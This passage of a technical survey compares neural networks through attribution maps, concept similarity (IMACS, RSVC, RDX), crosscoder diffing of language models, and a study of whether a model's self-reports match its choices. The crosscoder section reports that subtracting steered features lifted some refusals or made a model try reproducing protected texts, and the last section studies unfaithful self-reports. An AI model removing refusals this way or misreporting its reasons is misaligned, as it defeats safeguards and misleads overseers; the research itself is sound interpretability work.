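A direct check is to change the input features on which two maps disagree and compare the networks' responses. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 hardly affects P or Q, and lowering it to 0 removes nearly all of both outputs. The networks respond alike, so their maps disagree because of the attribution method. For A and B, lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 reduces A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged. These two networks do respond differently to $x_1$, although B still needs it to be present. With images, the check needs random masks as a control, because retrained copies may also differ in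 how well they tolerate missing pixels.

Researchers can also retrain the network on images in which only one planted cue, such as a small symbol, predicts the label, so that every accurate copy has to use that cue. If the maps for the same image still mark different places, the method is unreliable. If they mark the same place, the method can give repeatable maps when the networks rely on the same evidence, so low repeatability on ordinary images is more likely to reflect real differences between the networks.

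The average similarity between retrained copies can hide groups of copies with similar maps. Suppose three of six copies recognise a bird by its head and three by its tail, and their maps correlate at 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The average over all 15 pairs is 0.42. Six copies that differ only by random noise could have the same average, but all their pairs would correlate at about 0.42. Separate groups suggest that training reaches a few distinct solutions.

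Combining networks provides weaker evidence that the architectures picked up different information. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 networks, the correlation with human ratings was 0.73, compared with an average of 0.64 for single networks with the best backbone. Different information could explain this gain, but averaging 60 predictions also removes random errors.

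Whether it makes sense to average the maps depends on why they differ. If the differences are noise, the average map is a better estimate of what every copy relies on. If the copies learned different features, the average may describe none of them. For example, the average of A's and B's integrated gradients maps at (2, 1) is (1, 2), which is wrong for both.

Whether sensitivity to training is a problem also depends on what the maps are for. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) points out that it is valuable for debugging, when the aim is to learn why a particular network made a mistake. It is a drawback for people who use maps to study the subject of the data, for example to learn which signs in a tissue sample predict a disease. An engineer choosing which of two finished networks to deploy needs their individual maps, even if another training run would have produced different ones.

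## From maps of single inputs to features shared across a dataset

An attribution map describes only one input, even if it repeats after every retraining, and it does not identify the pattern behind the scores. Cross-testing would not distinguish a network that responds to the texture of a sheep's wool from one that responds to its colour, because the pixels of the flank contain both cues and would be enough for either network. Identifying the pattern requires comparing many inputs to find what the high-scoring regions have in common or which inputs produce similar activations.

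Averaging the maps over a dataset can hide the difference between the networks. At (2, 1), the integrated gradients maps with a (0, 0) baseline are (2, 1) for network A and (0, 3) for network B. At (1, 2), they are (1, 2) and (3, 0), so both networks have the same average map, (1.5, 1.5). Separating the inputs where $x_1$ is larger from those where $x_2$ is larger shows that B's whole score always goes to the smaller number. The result of a comparison therefore depends on how the inputs are grouped.

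### Clustering the highest-scoring regions

Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, compare two image classifiers by grouping the regions that matter most to each. Their method works as follows:

1. For each classifier, choose 100 images with equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, so that half of its predictions are wrong.
2. Cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid and use XRAI with Guided IG to find the five segments with the highest scores.
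3. Compute a Shapley value for each of these segments by blurring segments and recording how the prediction changes.
4. Pass the 500 segments from each classifier through a third network, whose activations serve as a description, or embedding, of each segment.
5. Group segments with similar embeddings using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
6. Compare the two classifiers' average scores in each cluster, and list the clusters with the largest gaps first.

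The second step saves computation. Sixteen segments can be visible or hidden in 65,536 combinations, while five have only 32.

Schoop and colleagues checked the method with a planted cue. They trained two classifiers on photographs of five kinds of flower, and for one of them they added a watermark at a random position to half of the sunflower images. The classifiers had similar accuracies on their own test sets, 94.9% for the one trained without watermarks and 91.8% for the one trained with them. When half of the test images of every flower had the watermark, the classifier trained without watermarks scored 95.1% and the one trained with them scored 79.6%.

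With three clusters, IMACS put most of the watermarks in a cluster of their own. The ordinary classifier's scores there were close to zero, while the second classifier's average score was higher than in any other cluster. Watermarks were also common in the images of other flowers that the second classifier mislabelled as sunflowers.

This shows that the method can find a planted cue, although a printed word is unusually easy to separate from petals and leaves. Another check compared a trained classifier with an untrained one, whose average scores were near zero in every cluster. This is a weak test because Shapley values divide up a change in the output, and an untrained network's output probably changes little whichever segments are blurred.

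The satellite-image case had no planted cue. One classifier learned to identify land use from images of European cities (EuroSAT) and the other from images of the United States (UC Merced). Both used seven classes that the collections share. They scored 93.3% and 95.1% on their own collections, but the European classifier scored only 38.7% on the American images.

For the "residential" class in the American images, IMACS found a cluster of vegetation segments that the European classifier scored highly. Almost all of these segments came from images that classifier had wrongly labelled residential. The American classifier gave high scores to a wider range of patterns, including angled roofs, streets and small buildings beside greenery. Reliance on vegetation could plausibly explain the errors, but Schoop and colleagues did not test this by adding or removing vegetation.

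The two averages in a cluster also come from different selections of images, since each classifier has its own sample and its own top segments. Part of a gap between the averages could therefore reflect the selection. Scoring every segment with both classifiers would remove this problem.

### How the embedding could bias the clusters

The third network in IMACS is an Inception-V2 trained on ImageNet, and the embedding comes from its final pooling layer. Schoop and colleagues chose an independent network because the two classifiers' embeddings are not directly comparable. They tested no other embedding, so the size of any bias from this choice is unknown, but there are reasons to expect some.

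ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs of objects. An embedding learned from it might put lawns and forests seen from above in one cluster even if a land-use classifier treats them differently. The cluster's average would then mix high and low scores. Both satellite classifiers were also pretrained on ImageNet, so the embedding may suit them better than networks without that pretraining.

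A more basic limitation is that the clusters group segments by their similarity in Inception-V2's embedding, not by how the classifiers represent them. Segments of a sheep's flank would fall in the same cluster whether a classifier responded to their texture or their colour. Equal averages therefore do not show that two classifiers have learned the same feature. Repeating the clustering with another embedding would show how stable the groups are, but not which cue each classifier uses.

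### Testing whether one network can represent another's concepts

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* proposes a method called RSVC, which groups image patches by the activations of the compared networks themselves. For each class, it takes the images that either network assigns to the class and cuts each into 16 patches. It enlarges the patches to the normal input size and runs both networks on them. One layer's activations in the first network form a table $H_1$, with a row for each patch and a column for each unit. RSVC approximates this table as a product:

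$$H_1 \approx U_1 W_1$$

Each of the ten rows of $W_1$ is a concept, meaning a direction in the layer. The table $U_1$ gives the strength of each concept in each patch. A person can judge what a concept responds to, such as the tail of a blue jay, by looking at the patches where it is strongest.

RSVC then uses the second network's activations, $H_2$, to predict these strengths. It looks for weights $M$ that minimise

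$$\frac{1}{n}\,\|H_2 M - U_1\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |M_{ij}|$$

where $n$ is the number of patches and the penalty keeps the number of units in each prediction small. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths on new images. A low score means that the second network's layer does not contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum of units can recover. RSVC also runs the test in the other direction.

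For A and B, each hidden unit can stand for a concept. On the inputs (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), each network's activations predict the other's first unit perfectly, because both units are $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$. Without the penalty, the best prediction of A's second unit from B's activations has a correlation of 0.71. This prediction cannot be perfect because B has the same activations for (0, 0) and (0, 2). The best prediction of B's second unit from A's activations has a correlation of 0.82.

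If every input has $x_1 \ge x_2$, all the predictions are perfect, because $x_2$ is then B's first activation minus its second. The networks hold the same information but use it differently, since A still returns $x_1 + x_2$ and B returns $3x_2$.

RSVC therefore also applies integrated gradients to the concept strengths instead of the pixels, with a baseline of zero, to measure how much each concept contributes to the class score. In a separate test, it replaces the real strengths with the predicted ones, one concept at a time, and records how the first network's output changes.

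The paper first tests RSVC on two ResNet-18s trained to classify birds. For one network, a pink square appeared on 70% of the training images of the common eider, a duck. For the other, it appeared on half the images of every class, so it was useless as a cue. RSVC found a concept for the square in the first network, and the second network's similarity to it was about 0. Two other eider concepts, which covered the plumage and the water, had high similarity. RSVC therefore detected the added difference without marking every concept as different.

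The paper also compares four pairs of existing networks, including a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but every pair except DINO and MAE had some concepts with low or medium similarity and considerable importance. The replacement test supports the importance scores. Replacing an important concept with a poorer prediction changed the class scores more, while replacing unimportant concepts had no effect.

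One of the ResNet-50's concepts for "barbell" responded to hands lifting a bar. Predictions of this response from ViT-S were too high for weight plates and too low for people, which suggests that ViT-S has no separate feature for the hands. An attribution map highlighting the bar and the hands could not have shown this.

The number of such differences depends on the settings. Raising the number of concepts from 10 to 20 added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones, and a stronger penalty lowered similarity. A retraining control is more reassuring, because two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 between DINO and MAE for each seed. But both DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights, so retraining from scratch might narrow the gap.

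### Finding inputs that only one network groups together

RSVC extracts concepts from each network separately, so concepts that the networks share can obscure the differences. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) therefore introduces RDX, a method that searches for the differences directly by looking for inputs that are close together in one network's representation but not in the other's.

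RDX starts by ranking, for each input $i$, all the other inputs by their distance from it. If input $j$ is the third closest, its rank is 3. Ranks make the networks comparable even if their activations have different scales. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ as the ranks in the two networks, the difference score is

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\, \frac{d_1(i,j) - d_2(i,j)}{\min\big(d_1(i,j),\, d_2(i,j)\big)}\right)$$

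Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to near neighbours. With $\gamma = 0.1$, ranks of 1 and 101 give a score of about −1, while ranks of 500 and 600, which differ by the same amount, give about −0.02. A strongly negative score means the first network places two inputs much closer together than the second does.

RDX clusters the inputs using these scores, discards the cluster with the least disagreement, and displays a small grid of images from each remaining cluster. For A and B, the pair (0, 0) and (0, 2) would stand out, because B gives both inputs the activations (0, 0) while A's activations for them are 2 apart.

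Kondapaneni and colleagues argue that existing explanation methods fail to reveal even known differences. They compared RDX with four methods that analyse one representation at a time: k-means, principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). RSVC uses this last kind of factorisation for ResNets. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them.

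| Known difference | Grids from RDX | Grids from other methods |
|---|---|---|
| The same digit network early and late in training (94% and 98% accuracy) | The early network grouped some unusual 3s, 5s and 8s together | NMF and k-means gave nearly the same grids for both; the sparse autoencoder made the early network look better organised |
| One network learned the same labels for upright and flipped digits, the other separate labels | The first network mixed upright and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s | NMF and k-means showed no clear connection with flipping |
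| One network mixed 4s and 9s | Focused on the mixing | One grid in six was relevant with NMF and with k-means |
| The "spotted wing" score removed from a list of 112 scores describing each bird | Birds with and without spotted wings appeared together | A variant of NMF gave similar, unrelated grids for both versions |

The early digit network shows why NMF struggled. The grids contained the images with the largest concept strengths, which were easy examples that both versions handled well. The versions differed on less typical images with lower strengths.

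This is good evidence against comparing networks by looking only at the top images for separately extracted concepts. It does not show that explanation methods in general fail, because the comparison included neither attribution maps nor RSVC's regression step, which found the pink square. Deciding whether a grid was relevant to a known difference also took visual judgement.

The design of the numerical test favours RDX. The binary success rate measures how often two images in a grid are closer in one network than in the other, using the same distance ranks that RDX uses to choose its images. RDX scored higher than the other methods in every comparison, but those methods were not designed to find such pairs. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can have the same success rate and very different grids, and they recommend against optimising the rate directly.

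RDX can also find differences that have little effect on a task. On photographs of maples, it compared CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, with a version fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals. Four of the five grids unique to the fine-tuned network contained a single species, while most of the original network's grids mixed several. Two of the single-species grids separated red maples from silver maples. But simple classifiers trained on either network's representation did reasonably well on the images in both grids, so the difference may not matter for classification.

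### One dictionary for two language models

Researchers who compare the internal features of language models call this model diffing. One tool for it is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two models. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder converts their activations into one list of feature strengths $a_i$. Each feature has a direction in each model, $d_i^{(1)}$ and $d_i^{(2)}$, and the crosscoder uses the same strengths to rebuild both sets of activations:

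$$h^{(1)} \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i^{(1)}, \qquad h^{(2)} \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i^{(2)}$$

This avoids having to match features afterwards. A feature that helps to rebuild only the first model's activations should have a direction of nearly zero length in the second. The usual measure is the relative length

$$\frac{\|d_i^{(1)}\|}{\|d_i^{(1)}\| + \|d_i^{(2)}\|}$$

which is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature and 1 for a feature exclusive to the first model.

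In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) report that earlier applications compared a model only with its own fine-tuned versions. They point out that the training objective favours shared features, which reduce the error for both models at once. In their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative length of only 0.89.

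Their version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into shared features and features exclusive to each model. An exclusive feature cannot help rebuild the other model's activations. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama and Qwen. They then tested selected features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model generates text.

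| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers in place of refusals |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refused to give a sandwich recipe | Attempted to reproduce protected texts, mostly inaccurately |
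| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Across 30 prompts each, the first two features strongly affected their own model and hardly affected the other. The copyright feature is the best sign that the method can reveal something new, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected it. The DeepSeek result is a weaker replication than it may appear, since that model is built on a Qwen3-8B network.

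### False positives among exclusive features

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured false positives with artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of two simulated models. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially with a small dictionary, but usually with more false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts labeled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

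They also state that most of the exclusive features in the real models do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method for screening and confirming its findings with other tests, and they argue that a missed difference is worse than a false alarm in a safety audit.

The fixed partition helps explain the false alarms. The main experiments reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features before training, however much the models differed. Even two identical models would have had this space, and training could fill it with concepts they share. Running the crosscoder on two copies of one model would show how many exclusive features appear when the models do not differ.

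The results also vary with the random seed used to train the crosscoder. In three runs with the 5% partition, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but American exceptionalism and several narrower features about China appeared in only two. Retraining the language models could add further variation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that explaining one trained model's internals does not by itself show that separately trained models work the same way.

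Jiralerspong and Bricken call the feature for alignment with the Communist Party "exclusive" to Qwen only in the sense that Qwen has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They stress that Llama may well represent the idea too.

### Whether a learned feature affects the output

A dictionary shows which features a model's activations contain, but the model may not use all of them. Suppose network A had a third hidden unit, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, with an outgoing weight of zero. Comparing activations would show that A contains B's second unit. But at (2, 1) that unit contributes −3 to B's output and nothing to A's.

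Attribution can measure this contribution. For a feature with strength $a_i$ and direction $d_i$ in a layer $h$, gradient times activation gives

$$r_i = a_i \left( d_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial h} \right)$$

where $S$ is the explained quantity, such as the score of the next word. Integrated gradients can replace the single gradient if the effect levels off. Steering answers a different question, because it shows what happens when someone strengthens a feature artificially, while attribution estimates how much the feature contributes at its normal strength on a particular input. Jiralerspong and Bricken found some features with a clear apparent meaning, such as one in Qwen related to Falun Gong, that had no consistent effect under steering. Attribution on ordinary prompts would be a useful second test of such features.

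Researchers can also compute attribution scores for a model's internal components without a dictionary. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* to study whether a language model uses the same components to report on its choices as to make them. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as a washing machine's price and noise. They trained the model only on examples of choices, then asked it in separate prompts to state the weights.

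The model learned to make good choices before it could accurately report the weights behind them. At an early checkpoint, the weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues froze both checkpoints and trained a small adapter, a set of additional weights, on top of each for a new character. They repeated this for other characters, producing 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported its weights faithfully.

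For each model, they gradually scaled the adapter's outputs from zero to full strength and used integrated gradients to attribute the change in the model's predictions to the adapter's components. They did this once for choices and once for self-reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of attribution scores.

| | Faithful models | Unfaithful models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity between choice and self-report scores | 0.34 | 0.08 |
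| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for self-reports | 38 | 38 |

The difference in mean similarity was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36. The layer results support the same conclusion, since both tasks depended most on the same layer in the faithful models.

These similarities compare two tasks within one model, so both lists cover the same components in the same order. This avoids the problem of matching components between two models. Each model gets a single number, which researchers can compare across models, much as label-free importance lets them compare networks with different outputs.

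The 32 pairs provide only narrow evidence because all the faithful models share one frozen checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones share another. Any other difference between the two checkpoints could also have affected the similarity. The averages do not show how reliably the score would classify a single model. Repeating the experiment with several independently trained checkpoints of each kind would be a stronger test of whether the similarity tracks faithful reporting.
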